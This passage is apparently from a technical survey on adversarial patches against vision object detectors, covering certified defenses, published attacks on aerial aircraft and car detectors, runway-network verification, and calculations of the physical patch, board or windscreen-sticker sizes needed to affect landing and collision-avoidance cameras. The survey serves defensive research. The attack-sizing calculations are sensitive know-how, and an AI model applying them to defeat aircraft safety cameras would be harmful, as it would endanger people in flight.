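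Shape made little difference either, unlike for vertical band voting. Xiang and colleagues tried nine rectangles, each covering 1% of the image, with aspect ratios from 16:1 to 1:16. Far-patch certified recall stayed at about 59%, close-patch at about 47%, and over-patch between 16.8% and 21.3%. A long, thin patch is less of a problem for half-images because the detector can use the parts of the object beyond the patch's long edges. In a 1,024-pixel frame, a 16:1 patch is about 410 pixels long but only 26 wide.

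Each of these results covers a single patch shape. If the attacker can choose any of the nine, an object needs a certificate against all of them, so over-patch certified recall is at most 16.8% and probably lower. This matters for an operator who does not know whether to expect a square panel or a long strip. However, a certificate for one shape also covers any smaller shape that fits inside it, so a result for a square also applies to a circle drawn inside that square.

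### Objects smaller than the patch

Xiang and colleagues found that 47.2% of the objects in COCO take up less than 1% of the image, compared with 9.7% in VOC. A 1% patch can cover most of these objects completely, and then every half-image that hides the patch also hides the object. These objects are therefore almost impossible to certify using half-images, however good the method is.

Whether a patch can cover an object depends on the object's shape as well as its area. In the 1,024-pixel frame, an object 300 pixels long and 30 high covers only 0.9% of the image, but a square patch 102 pixels wide leaves almost 200 pixels of its length visible. An object 150 pixels square covers about 2%, yet the same patch placed in the middle leaves a border only 24 pixels wide. An aircraft seen head-on is closer to the first case than its small area suggests, but only if its wingspan in the image is longer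 than the patch.

Small objects explain only part of the low over-patch results. If ObjectSeeker certified no objects smaller than 1% of the image, YOLOR's 15.5% on COCO would mean that about 29% of the larger objects were certified. The same calculation gives only 20% for VOC, where more than 90% of objects are larger than the patch. ObjectSeeker therefore failed to certify most of the objects that were too large for a 1% patch to cover.

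One reason is that recognisable parts of the object have to remain visible on opposite sides of the patch, so the object must be more than slightly larger than the patch. Another is probably the stricter confidence threshold for masked boxes on VOC. With a base threshold of 0.3, a masked box needed a confidence of 0.86 on VOC and 0.70 on COCO. The detector may label part of a dog correctly, but with a confidence below 0.86.

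Xiang and colleagues grouped the VOC objects by size and found that larger objects had higher certified recall against all three kinds of patch, and that size mattered most against over-patches. A runway should therefore become easier to certify as the aircraft approaches, as long as the patch does not grow with it in the image. A sheet lying on the runway also looks larger from closer up, so coming closer does not by itself uncover more of the runway.

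The certificate is also conservative in one respect, because the proof covers patterns that a real attacker, working with ink or a screen in changing light, cannot produce. An object without a certificate may therefore still be safe from any patch someone could actually make.

### Certified work since ObjectSeeker

ObjectSeeker still appears to be the strongest certified defense for object detectors against hiding patches. The 2025 comparison by Zheng and colleagues included only one other certified defense, DetectorGuard, and no later certified defense appears to beat ObjectSeeker.

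Later work on certified patch defenses has mostly covered classification, including *PatchDEMUX* (2025), HiCert by Zhou and colleagues, and *MRCert* (October 2026). Lyu and colleagues suggest that future work extend CertMask to patches of unknown size, which ObjectSeeker's half-images already handle for detectors.

*SpaNN* (2025), a method for detecting several patches at once, uses as a baseline a version of ObjectSeeker that acts as an alarm. This version uses IoA to check the objects found in the masked images. It does not raise ObjectSeeker's certified recall.

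Bougacha and colleagues list work that builds on their runway dataset. Their list includes Conformal mean Average Precision, a measure that adds statistical uncertainty guarantees to YOLO detectors, but none of the listed work provides a patch certificate.

*Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline* (Liu, Chi and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest recent work on guarantees for full-size detectors. It also aims to rule out disappearing objects, but under slight changes to the whole image instead of a patch. The method runs the detector on random examples of such changes, estimates the range of its outputs, and checks whether the object's box would survive throughout that range. Unlike earlier verification methods for detectors, the check includes non-maximum suppression, the step in which YOLO discards overlapping boxes.

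The resulting guarantee is probabilistic, such as 99% confidence that the detector will find the object in at least 99% of the slightly changed images. For those two levels, the formula for the first step gives about 2,000 random samples. Liu and colleagues chose sampling because exact methods do not scale to such networks. For a 640-by-640-pixel input, even a basic calculation of how much each number in a YOLO network could change may need more than 5,000 gigabytes of memory. ObjectSeeker avoids that calculation because it does not analyse the network's interior. It only needs the detector to give the same output whenever it receives the same half-image.

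Sampling random patches would not give a useful guarantee, because almost all of them are harmless, and the 1% of cases the guarantee does not cover could include every pattern an attacker would want to use.

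## Experiments on aerial and runway images

Every certified recall figure so far comes from everyday photographs or street scenes. Researchers have attacked aerial-image detectors with patches, without certifying any defense. They have also proved that some small runway networks withstand faint noise or changes in lighting, but those proofs don't cover patches.

### Hiding parked aircraft from above

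Most patch attacks involving aircraft target software that searches satellite or drone pictures for planes on the ground. In *Adversarial Patch Camouflage Against Aerial Detection*, Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues (2020) proposed patches as a substitute for camouflage nets, which are hard to spread over something as large as an aircraft. They attacked a YOLOv2 detector on satellite images from the public DOTA dataset, cut into 1,024 by 1,024 pixel squares. They optimised each patch on 2,200 of these squares and tested it on another 850. They added the patches to the images digitally and made no physical ones.

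Adhikari and colleagues treated the detector's output on the unaltered images as correct, so its AP without a patch is 100% by definition. A patch a tenth as wide and high as the aircraft's bounding box, or 1% of the box's area, lowered AP to 37.8%. Random noise of the same size lowered it only to 94.0%, so nearly all the damage came from the pattern. A patch twice as wide and high lowered AP to 5.6%, but noise of that size lowered it to 52.3% by covering part of the aircraft. When they placed the larger patch next to the aircraft rather than on it, AP was 83.3%.

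Lian, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection*, had much more success with patches beside the aircraft. They tested ten detectors and designed a separate patch for each detector and position. The table gives AP, again as a percentage of the result on clean images.

| Detector | Random noise on the aircraft | Designed patch on the aircraft | Designed patch beside the aircraft |
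|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 94.2 | 6.3 | 20.7 |
| YOLOv3 | 95.1 | 59.2 | 64.5 |
| YOLOv5n | 94.9 | 83.9 | 39.4 |
| YOLOv5s | 95.2 | 63.6 | 60.7 |
| YOLOv5m | 96.4 | 73.5 | 55.2 |
| YOLOv5l | 96.7 | 72.1 | 54.2 |
| YOLOv5x | 96.6 | 73.9 | 62.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | 81.4 | 32.9 | 30.3 |
| SSD | 75.7 | 25.1 | 44.6 |
| Swin | 89.1 | 73.6 | 57.9 |

For seven of the ten detectors, the patch beside the aircraft was more effective than the one on it. Adhikari and colleagues had used the same public YOLOv2 model, so their side patch must have been so much weaker because of differences in the patches or the test images. The table also shows that YOLOv2 is unusually easy to fool with a patch on the aircraft, so the very low AP in the 2020 experiments probably overstates the danger to newer detectors.

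A detector also uses an aircraft's surroundings, so changing them can make it miss an aircraft that is itself unaltered. In *Contextual Adversarial Attack Against Aerial Detection in the Physical World*, Lian, Wang and colleagues (2023) examined which parts of an image most influenced aerial detectors and found that the area around the target had a strong influence. They then designed patterns for that area that left the target uncovered.

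The attacker also does not need to know which detector is in use. In the 2022 benchmark, a patch designed against YOLOv5m and placed beside the aircraft lowered the average precision of the other nine detectors to between 41% and 64%. Lian and colleagues' patches also fooled the detectors in scaled-down physical tests.

These attacks only partly match the patch sets that the earlier certificates cover. The patches are much smaller than the ones those certificates consider. On an aircraft 100 pixels square, the smaller patch of Adhikari and colleagues is 10 pixels on a side, or about 0.01% of the image. But they put one on every aircraft, so an image of a busy airfield contains many more patches than a single-patch proof allows.

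### Printed patches around cars

The best outdoor evidence comes from tests on cars. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) printed two designs on coated paper: a sheet of 1.19 by 0.84 metres for the car's roof, and three strips, each 3.2 metres long and 20 centimetres wide, laid on the ground around the car. They filmed the cars from a building about 40 metres up and from a drone at 60 metres, and ran a YOLOv3 car detector on the video.

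YOLOv3 gives each candidate box an objectness score, which measures how likely the box is to contain an object of any kind. Du and colleagues divided a car's average score with the patch by its average score without it. For two cars parked in sunlight on a street, the roof sheet gave ratios of 0.25 and 0.29, and the strips gave 0.43 and 0.75. Suppose a car normally scores 0.9 and the detection threshold is 0.5. The detector would miss the car at a ratio of 0.25, which lowers the score to about 0.23, but would still find it at a ratio of 0.75, which lowers the score to about 0.68.

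The results varied a lot with the setting. For the white car, the ratio with a roof sheet was 0.29 on the street but 0.75 in a car park filmed from the drone, although both tests took place in sunlight and each used a patch designed for its location.

In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) repeated the digital part of this work with the same patch sizes. In edited images, the strips around the car reduced objectness by 85.51% on average, compared with 72.59% for the roof patch. Strips on only two sides reduced it by 67.43%. Outdoors, the roof patch worked better than the strips around the car. Woo and Lee suggest that this is because a roof patch stays aligned with the car, while small placement errors or a change of viewpoint shift the strips relative to it.

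That reversal rests on very little data. Woo and Lee take their outdoor figures from Du and colleagues, so both papers rely on a single set of recordings from 2021. The two designs can be compared directly only on two parked cars on one street.

The choice of measure also affects the conclusions. Measured by AP, the roof patch was slightly more damaging even in edited images, lowering the detector's AP from 56.2% to 6.0%, while the strips lowered it to 7.5%. Patches designed with simulated rain, fog and snow gave a lower AP than patches designed without simulated weather in all six of Woo and Lee's comparisons. For the strips, AP was 4.9% with the simulation and 7.5% without. Woo and Lee nevertheless conclude that the simulation does not help the attacker, because patches designed with it usually reduced objectness less. AP is the more relevant measure here because a hiding attack must make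 the detector miss the object, and a lower objectness score may not do that.

### From an overhead view to a forward-looking one

Two findings probably also apply to landing and collision-avoidance cameras. A patch can hide an object without touching it, so keeping people off the runway surface would not be enough protection. A patch can also still work after printing, sunlight and tens of metres of air have degraded its pattern.

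The effect sizes are much less transferable. A camera looking straight down sees a flat sheet square-on and, at a fixed height, always at about the same size, so Du and colleagues could design each patch for roughly the size it would have in the picture. During a landing approach, the camera sees a sheet on the ground at a slant and at a changing size. When Adhikari and colleagues halved the width of their larger patch, its advantage over random noise fell from 47 percentage points of AP to 24.

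The objects look different too. An overhead image shows a parked aircraft's full outline of wings, fuselage and tail, but an intruder coming head-on appears as a thin line with a blob in the middle. The parked aircraft also stands on pavement where an attacker can lay a sheet, while an intruder may have only sky around it. These tests don't include runways as targets. The AP figures from overhead images are therefore poor estimates of how a patch would affect either kind of forward-looking camera.

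### Patches in front of a flying camera

In *Flying Adversarial Patches* (2023), Hanfeld, Höhne and colleagues attacked the network of a small multirotor drone that follows a person. The network takes a greyscale image of 160 by 96 pixels and returns the person's position relative to the drone. A second drone would carry a printed patch into view, so that the network returns a position the attacker chose and the first drone flies to the wrong place.

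The second drone can carry only a few patterns, so one pattern has to produce several wrong answers. The attacker selects among them by flying closer or further to one side, which changes the pattern's size and place in the image. Hanfeld and colleagues therefore optimised the pattern together with a list of placements, one for each desired answer. Adjusting the pattern and placements at once tended to get stuck on poor placements. The best method also tried random new placements at intervals and kept those that worked better. With two desired answers, a person one metre ahead and one metre to the left or right, its average error was 42% lower than with simultaneous adjustment alone.

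They pasted the pattern into recorded images rather than testing the attack in flight, so their claim that an attacker could gain full control of the drone is still a prediction. The network's task also differs from intruder detection, because it locates a person rather than the other drone. The attack does show that a patch could appear beside an intruder even in open sky.

Hanfeld and colleagues describe an earlier experiment, closer to navigation, in which Nemcovsky and colleagues attacked visual odometry. Visual odometry works out how far a camera has moved by comparing successive images. Patches at fixed positions caused large errors in the estimated distance, in simulation and in real tests. Such errors could matter to an aircraft that navigates by camera, but the experiment didn't involve runways or object detection.

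A tire mark is the nearest thing to a patch on a runway. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) examines Boeing's TaxiNet, which uses a forward-facing camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the runway centreline and its heading error. In a flight simulator, the researchers varied the position and appearance of a tire mark on the runway. It had a negligible effect, so they dropped it from later tests. But the mark wasn't designed to cause an error. Small patches of random noise were also almost harmless on the satellite images, so the TaxiNet result is reassuring about ordinary tire marks but not about adversarial patches.

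### Training a runway network against attacks

In *Federated Adversarial Learning for Robust Autonomous Landing Runway Detection*, Li, Angelov and colleagues (2024) used federated learning, in which several parties train a shared network without showing each other their images. Five parties each trained on clean and attacked versions of 2,800 images from LARD, the predecessor of the runway dataset LARD 2.0.

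The resulting network had an average error of 19.5% on clean synthetic images and 21.4% on attacked ones. The error rose from 26.3% to 29.0% on real photographs, but there were only 103 of these. Although the paper is about runway detection, this error is an average over six quantities that describe the aircraft's position and orientation, such as distance along the track, pitch and roll, so it does not measure how often the network would miss a runway.

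The tests used seven standard attack algorithms. Most change the whole image slightly, and one changes scattered pixels, but none confines its changes to a single region as a patch does. Li and colleagues provide no certificate of robustness, and they used the same algorithm to make the training and test images, so an unfamiliar attack may raise the error by more than the small amount they measured.

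### Proving bounds on a runway box

In *Verification for Object Detection*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024) proved bounds on the accuracy of a runway detector's boxes using IBP IoU, a method from Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA. Given an image and a permitted range of disturbances, the method calculates the lowest IoU that the detector's box could have with the true runway box.

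The calculation first uses an existing verification tool to find how far each edge of the detected box could move. It then finds the lowest possible IoU by quickly checking the few combinations in which every edge is at one end of its range. The lowest IoU must occur at one of these because IoU never falls when one edge moves towards its true position while the others stay still.

Suppose the true runway box covers columns 100 to 200 and rows 50 to 90, an area of 4,000 pixels. Under the permitted disturbances, the left edge of the detected box stays between columns 95 and 110, the right edge between columns 190 and 205, and the two horizontal edges between rows 48 and 54 and rows 86 and 93. The worst case is the smallest box, which covers 80 × 32 = 2,560 pixels, all of them on the runway. Its IoU is 2,560/4,000 = 0.64, so the detection always passes a threshold of 0.5.

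A cruder method would find the range of each area separately and then combine the extremes. It would pair the smallest overlap, 2,560 pixels, with the largest possible box, 4,950 pixels, and get

$$\frac{2{,}560}{4{,}000 + 4{,}950 - 2{,}560} \approx 0.40.$$

No single box has both of those areas, but the cruder method cannot rule out such a box, so it fails to prove a true result.

Cohen and colleagues tested a small network on 40 synthetic LARD images, taken between 0.33 and 1.08 nautical miles from a runway in Reykjavík and shrunk to 256 by 256 pixels. When each pixel could change by up to 0.0004, they proved an IoU of at least 0.5 for 97% of the runways, compared with 25% using a cruder method. At 0.0008, the better method proved this for 28%. They also proved results for small changes in brightness and contrast.

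On the usual scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), a change of 0.0004 is about a tenth of one brightness level out of 255. A patch can change a pixel by 1, which is 2,500 times as much. The runway boxes in these images cover 70 to 706 pixels, so a patch covering 1% of the image, or 655 pixels, could hide most of them completely.

Even for faint noise, a proof about the detector's bounding box covers only the first stage of the system. Cohen and colleagues compared their result with an earlier one by Kouvaros and colleagues for a network that marks key points on the runway. Their detector passed on every image with noise up to 0.0002, but the key-point network did so only up to 0.00000001. A guarantee for the whole system could therefore be no stronger than the key-point network's limit.

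Elboher, Raviv and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification of Deep Neural Networks for Object Detection*, treat the same kind of disturbance with a method that can also find failures. IoU involves a division, which most verification tools do not support. But the IoU exceeds a threshold $\tau$ exactly when

$$A_I - \tau A_U > 0,$$

where $A_I$ is the area of the intersection and $A_U$ that of the union. Elboher and colleagues added layers to the network that compute the left-hand side, and then asked a standard tool whether it could ever become zero or negative.

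On LARD, this settled about 60% of the cases, and in most of those the tool produced a disturbed image on which the detector failed. The method of Cohen and colleagues proved more cases safe but could not prove any unsafe. The detector was weak, with a mean IoU of only 0.52 on runway images, so many of its boxes must have been near or below the 0.5 threshold even without a disturbance.

### A verified classifier for taxiing

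Proofs also exist for a network that recognises aircraft on the ground. In *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*, Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024) examined an Airbus prototype that labels objects seen from a taxiing aircraft. It takes an image already centred on the object and shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, and labels it "aircraft", "vehicle", "person" or "negative" (no object). It correctly classified 1,145 of 1,342 test images.

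The analysis of noise and brightness finished for 1,097 of the correctly labelled images. The verifier proved that the label stayed correct for 958 of them (87%) when the brightness of the whole picture could shift by up to 0.5, half the full range. When each pixel could change separately, it proved this for only 235 images (21%) with changes of up to 0.05, and for 14 with changes of up to 0.1. For contrast changes of up to 50%, it proved that the label stayed correct for 839 of the 1,145 images.

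The large difference between brightness and noise comes from how much freedom each gives an attacker. A brightness change applies a single number to every pixel, while noise lets the attacker choose 1,024 numbers, each within a narrow range. With a patch of 3 by 3 pixels, slightly less than 1% of this image, the attacker would choose nine numbers, each anywhere from black to white, and one of 900 positions.

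The same kind of tool could in principle check such a patch one position at a time, as the defense of Chiang and colleagues does, but Elboher and colleagues did not try this. At their average of 315 seconds for a successful proof with noise of 0.05, checking every position in one image would take more than three days, though queries with only nine free pixels might be faster. Even a successful proof would cover only the label of an already cropped image, and would not show that a detector could find the aircraft in a full camera frame.

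### The missing experiments

| Study | Camera view | Target | Disturbance | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adhikari and colleagues | Overhead | Parked aircraft | Patch | No |
| Lian and colleagues, 2022 | Overhead | Parked aircraft | Patch | No |
| Du and colleagues | Overhead | Cars | Printed patch | No |
| Woo and Lee | Overhead | Cars | Patch | No |
| Hanfeld and colleagues | Forward, in flight | Person | Patch | No |
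| Li and colleagues | Forward, on approach | Runway | Seven non-patch attacks | No |
| Cohen and colleagues | Forward, on approach | Runway | Noise, brightness, contrast | Yes |
| Elboher and colleagues, detector | Forward, on approach | Runway | Noise | Yes |
| Elboher and colleagues, classifier | From a taxiing aircraft | Aircraft, vehicles, people | Noise, brightness, contrast | Yes |

None of the studies in the table proves robustness to patches, and none tests a detector that must find another aircraft in flight, with or without an attack. There appears to be no published test of an adversarial patch against a runway detector, even in edited images, and no published certificate against patches for detectors of runways or airborne aircraft.

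Runway detectors are probably vulnerable to patches, since patches lowered the AP of all ten overhead detectors and several runway systems use detectors from the same YOLO family. But nobody has measured how large a patch would have to be, or from what distance it would work.

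## How large runways, aircraft and patches appear in the image

Benchmark certificates give the patch's size in pixels or as a share of the image, but a real attacker makes a patch from fabric or board, measured in metres. Converting between the two requires knowing the camera and flight path. LARD 2.0 documents both for runways, and a public dataset of aircraft filmed in flight documents a second camera. Unless a source is named, the sizes below are calculated from those documents, assuming flat ground, clear air and a lens without distortion.

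### Converting metres to pixels

The LARD 2.0 images are 1,024 pixels square, and the example scenario file that Bougacha and colleagues print sets the field of view to 60° in both directions. Half the image, 512 pixels, therefore spans 30°, which gives a focal length in pixels of

$$f = \frac{512}{\tan 30^\circ} \approx 887.$$

An object of width $w$ that faces the camera at distance $x$ is $fw/x$ pixels wide, where the focal length $f$ is 887 pixels. One metre therefore covers one pixel at a distance of 887 metres.

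Flat ground looks much shorter than this, because the camera sees it at a shallow angle. From a level camera at height $h$, a point on the ground at distance $x$ appears $fh/x$ pixels below the horizon. A strip of ground that starts at distance $x$ and is $l$ metres long is therefore

$$fh\left(\frac{1}{x} - \frac{1}{x+l}\right) = \frac{fhl}{x(x+l)}$$

pixels tall. Standing upright, the same strip would be $fl/x$ pixels tall, so lying flat shrinks it by a factor of $h/(x+l)$.

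The approach path determines $h$. LARD 2.0 measures the vertical angle from a point on the runway 305 metres beyond the threshold, the line that marks the start of the landing surface. On a 3° approach, a camera $d$ metres before the threshold is therefore at a height of

$$h = (d + 305)\tan 3^\circ.$$

A small sheet lying flat at the threshold appears about 1/18 as tall from 6,000 metres as it would if it stood upright. The fraction rises to about 1/15 from 1,000 metres and 1/9 from 280 metres.

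*How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (Cappi, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes the general conversion. One matrix gives the positions of the runway's corners relative to the camera, and another projects them onto the image. For a level camera pointing straight along the runway, the two matrices reduce to the divisions above.

### The runway along the approach

LARD 2.0 covers approaches from 6,000 to 280 metres before the threshold. The table gives the bounding box of a runway 45 metres wide and 3,000 metres long. The aircraft follows a 3° path along the extended centreline, and the camera is level, without roll.

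| Distance to threshold (m) | Camera height (m) | Box, width × height (pixels) | Share of image (%) | Share of box filled by runway (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 330 | 7 × 16 | 0.010 | 83 |
| 3,000 | 173 | 13 × 26 | 0.032 | 75 |
| 2,000 | 121 | 20 × 32 | 0.061 | 70 |
| 1,000 | 68 | 40 × 45 | 0.17 | 63 |
| 500 | 42 | 80 × 64 | 0.49 | 57 |
| 280 | 31 | 143 × 89 | 1.2 | 54 |

Between the first row and the last, the runway's image becomes 21 times as wide but only 5.5 times as tall, because the aircraft descends as it approaches and the viewing angle to the surface stays shallow. A runway that appears 30 pixels wide is about 1,330 metres away.

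As the aircraft approaches, the near end of the runway takes up a growing share of the runway's bounding box. The first 300 metres, a tenth of the runway's length, account for 14% of the box's height from 6,000 metres away and 57% from 280 metres. In the last seconds of the approach, a patch near the threshold therefore covers far more of the visible runway than the same patch would at the far end.

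Fine markings are invisible for most of the approach. A threshold stripe is typically about 1.8 metres wide, which covers a quarter of a pixel at 6,000 metres and 1.6 pixels at 1,000 metres. Cappi and colleagues expect detection from a few kilometres away to rely mainly on the runway's outline and its largest markings, perhaps with help from surroundings such as the control tower.

Few real approaches are perfectly straight and level, so the next table changes one assumption at a time for the runway at 6,000 metres, using the limits of LARD 2.0.

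| Change from the straight view | Box at 6,000 m (pixels) | Share of image (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 × 16 | 0.010 |
| Aircraft 3° to one side of the centreline | 21 × 16 | 0.033 |
| Roll of 30° | 13 × 17 | 0.021 |
| Camera turned 24° to one side (yaw) | 8 × 18 | 0.014 |
| Approach path of 1.8° | 7 × 10 | 0.006 |
| Approach path of 5.2° | 7 × 28 | 0.018 |
| Camera pitched 15° down | 7 × 17 | 0.011 |
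| Camera pitched 15° up | 7 × 18 | 0.012 |

Pitch affects apparent size the least, so it matters little that the sources give different ranges for it. The LARD 2.0 paper gives −15° to +5°, while the conference slides of Bougacha and colleagues give −5° to 15°. Pitch mostly moves the runway up or down in the image. Even at 280 metres, 15° in either direction changes the box's width and height by at most about 11%.

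Lateral offset has the largest effect on how much of its bounding box the runway fills. At 6,000 metres and 3° to one side, the aircraft is 314 metres from the centreline, so the runway crosses the box diagonally and fills only 26% of it. Most of the rest is grass and taxiways, and a patch there counts as an over-patch. LARD 2.0 allows up to 30° of roll beyond 4,500 metres, 15° between 4,500 and 2,500 metres, and 10° over the last 2,500 metres.

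These calculations fit the boxes in the original LARD dataset fairly well. *LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2025) reports that the vast majority of boxes are larger than 25 by 25 pixels, which is about 0.01% of a 2,448 by 2,648 image. At the dataset's greatest distance, roughly 5,260 metres before the threshold, the calculation gives 0.013% for a straight view. Most of the measured boxes have a height between 0.5 and 1.5 times their width, and the runway fills between 20% and 80% of most of them. For a straight view, the calculated height-to-width ratio is 2.4 at 6,000 metres and drops below 1.5 only within about 1,700 metres of the threshold, but with the aircraft 3° to one side it is 0.8. The measured shapes therefore probably reflect how many of the images come from off-centre positions.

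The calculation can be checked more closely against the Reykjavík images that Cohen and colleagues used for their proofs, which were taken 0.33 to 1.08 nautical miles away. The runway boxes in them covered 0.11% to 1.08% of the image. If those distances run to the aiming point 300 metres beyond the threshold, as LARD's usually do, the calculation gives 0.08% at the farthest distance and 1.0% at the nearest. The close agreement is partly luck, because the calculation assumes that the original LARD images also have a 60° field of view and ignores the actual length of the Reykjavík runway.

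According to the project's documentation, deel-ai's *LARD dataset*, the labels give the camera's position and orientation and the pixel coordinates of every visible runway corner. A short program could use these labels to compute the true distribution of box sizes at each distance, which would make such calculations unnecessary.

### Sheets and boards on the ground

The next table uses the same camera and approach path for two patches at the threshold. One is a sheet 10 metres square lying flat, and the other is a board of the same size standing upright and facing the aircraft. A board that large would probably be noticed on the runway, but a wall or an advertising screen beside it could be the same size. The last column gives the width of an upright square that would fill 1% of the image, the standard patch size in the *ObjectSeeker* tests.

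| Distance (m) | Flat sheet, width × height (pixels) | Flat sheet, share of image (%) | Upright board (pixels) | Upright board, share of image (%) | Width of a 1% patch (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 1.5 × 0.08 | 0.00001 | 1.5 × 1.5 | 0.0002 | 690 |
| 3,000 | 3.0 × 0.17 | 0.00005 | 3.0 × 3.0 | 0.0008 | 350 |
| 1,000 | 8.9 × 0.6 | 0.0005 | 8.9 × 8.9 | 0.0075 | 115 |
| 280 | 32 × 3.3 | 0.010 | 32 × 32 | 0.096 | 32 |

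The flat sheet appears less than one pixel tall until the aircraft is about 670 metres from the threshold. Before then, it can change the brightness of a few pixels but can't show a pattern with any vertical detail. An attacker can compensate by stretching the pattern along the runway, like the elongated letters painted on roads. But to appear 10 pixels tall, a sheet starting at the threshold must be 32 metres long when seen from 280 metres, about 200 metres long from 1,000 metres and more than 1,500 metres long from 6,000 metres. A pattern stretched for one of these distances will have the wrong proportions at the others.

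An upright board is more dangerous than one lying flat because it keeps its proportions in the image. It covers an area equal to 2% of the runway's box from 6,000 metres and 8% from 280 metres. The share grows because the board's width and height increase at the same rate as the camera approaches, while the runway's height increases more slowly.

The benchmark's 1% patch is 102 pixels on a side, a tenth of the image's width at any distance, and far larger than the 10-metre board or the flat sheet appears. The board would fill 1% of the image only from 87 metres away, much closer than the LARD 2.0 approach gets. A sheet lying flat beyond the threshold could never fill the 102-pixel square on this approach, because even from 280 metres the threshold is only 97 pixels below the horizon. A very wide sheet could cover the same area of the image, but from 1,000 metres, one as long as the runway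 would have to be about 420 metres wide.

A 1% patch is also wider than the runway until the aircraft is 390 metres from the threshold. The runway is therefore longer than the patch in at least one direction only during the last 110 metres of the LARD 2.0 approach. ObjectSeeker's use of half-images depends on this condition if the patch may be anywhere in the image.

The benchmark sets the boundary between close-patches and far-patches at 10% of the image, so the equivalent distance on the ground also changes as the aircraft approaches. When the aircraft is 6,000 metres out, a patch to one side of the runway counts as far only if the gap is more than about 690 metres. At 1,000 metres, a gap of 115 metres is enough. Seen from the start of the approach, nearly everything on a typical airfield therefore counts as close to the runway.

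All these sizes assume the patch is about as far away as the runway. A patch nearer the camera can be much smaller. For example, a board 100 metres from the camera needs to be only 4.5 metres wide to span the full width, in the image, of a runway 1,000 metres away.

### Stickers on the glass

A sticker on the lens cover or windscreen is the extreme case. It moves with the camera, so it covers the same share of the image throughout the approach, while the runway grows from 0.01% to 1.2% of the image.

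A 1% patch spans 0.115 metres for every metre of distance from the camera, so it is 5.8 centimetres wide on a windscreen half a metre away and 5.8 millimetres wide on a cover 5 centimetres away. A patch that would take hundreds of metres of material at the airport is therefore easy to fit on the aircraft. LARD assumes a camera at the nose, where the patch would be on the protective cover, but the real landing photographs in the original dataset come mostly from cameras inside the cockpit, behind a windscreen.

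A sticker this close is out of focus because the camera is focused on the distance. Each pixel collects light through the whole lens opening, so a sticker affects every pixel whose cone of light touches it. With an opening 5 millimetres across, the affected region is 5 millimetres wider than the sticker, measured on the glass. A sticker 5.3 centimetres wide on the windscreen affects a square covering 1% of the image. On the cover 5 centimetres away, the blur has a much larger effect, so a sticker less than 1 millimetre wide can slightly alter pixels across a square covering the same share of the image. A certificate has to count all these pixels as part of the patch, even if each changes only a little.

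Blur also limits the attacker, because pattern details smaller than the lens opening are mostly lost and a sticker smaller than the opening cannot completely block the light to any pixel. At 6,000 metres, the runway takes up 4 by 9 millimetres on the windscreen, but a sticker would have to be about 9 by 14 millimetres to cover it completely.

### Intruders in two cameras

The Airborne Object Tracking dataset contains almost six million greyscale images taken from aircraft in flight. The organisers' AIcrowd page, *Airborne Object Tracking Challenge*, gives a resolution of 2,448 by 2,048 pixels, a field of view of 67.8° by 56.8° and 0.48 milliradians per pixel. Each pixel therefore spans 48 centimetres at a distance of 1 kilometre.

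The table compares this camera with LARD 2.0's for a light aircraft seen head-on with its wings level. The aircraft has a wingspan of 11 metres and is assumed to be 2.7 metres tall.

| Distance (km) | LARD 2.0 camera, width × height (pixels) | Share of image (%) | Airborne Object Tracking camera (pixels) | Share of image (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.8 × 2.4 | 0.0022 | 23 × 5.6 | 0.0026 |
| 2 | 4.9 × 1.2 | 0.0006 | 11 × 2.8 | 0.0006 |
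| 4 | 2.4 × 0.6 | 0.0001 | 5.7 × 1.4 | 0.0002 |

The second camera's advantage comes entirely from having more pixels, since its field of view is slightly wider. Shrinking its images to a width of 1,024 pixels would reduce the aircraft at 1 kilometre from 23 pixels wide to 9.6. The widths given for this camera may be slightly too large because they use the organisers' average angle per pixel. With an ideal lens of the kind assumed for LARD, the same aircraft would be 20 pixels wide near the centre of the image.

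The aircraft fills only part of even these small boxes. A wing 20 centimetres thick is less than half a pixel thick at 1 kilometre in the sharper camera, so it may appear only as a faint line on either side of the fuselage. Roll makes the box larger without making the aircraft easier to see. In a 45° bank, the 23-by-5.6-pixel box becomes about 20 by 20 pixels, three times the area, and most of the added area is background. AIcrowd reports camera roll of up to 60° in steep turns.

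The dataset's own labels suggest similar sizes but are too rough for an exact check. Half of the distances in the planned encounters lie between 600 and 2,000 metres, and the labelled objects cover between 4 and 1,000 pixels, with an average of about 0.01% of the image, or 500 pixels. The model aircraft would cover 500 pixels at about 500 metres. One example label shows an aeroplane at 1,366 metres in a box of 6 by 6 pixels, where the calculation gives 17 by 4. But annotators marked tiny objects with circles of radius 3 pixels and small objects with circles of radius 8, so that box is probably a standard marker rather than the aeroplane's true outline. The distances are more reliable because they come from satellite positioning. *Long Range Object-Level Monocular Depth Estimation for UAVs* (2023) reports that they are straight-line distances from the camera and that wrong values occur mainly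 for objects labelled as closer than 10 metres.

The distance at which an intruder must be detected depends on the aircraft that has to avoid it. For small drones, *AirTrack* (Ghosh, Patrikar and colleagues, 2022) lists required ranges of 666 to 1,222 metres from an industry standard, depending on the drone's speed and turning rate. An 11-metre wingspan covers 34 pixels at the shorter range and 19 at the longer one in the Airborne Object Tracking camera, but only 15 and 8 in LARD 2.0's. The AirTrack system tracked at least 95% of aircraft out to 700 metres, which leaves 10 seconds before the two aircraft meet at the dataset's fastest closing speed of 70 metres per second. Detecting the intruder at 4 kilometres would leave 57 seconds, but its wings would span fewer than six pixels.

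A patch covering 1% of the image is much larger than such an aircraft. In the Airborne Object Tracking images, it is 224 pixels on a side, which corresponds to 107 metres at 1 kilometre, or almost ten wingspans. A patch 1 metre square painted on the intruder itself would cover about two pixels by two at that distance, or 0.0001% of the image. It would still take up 3.4% of the aircraft's box at any distance, because the patch and the aircraft shrink together.

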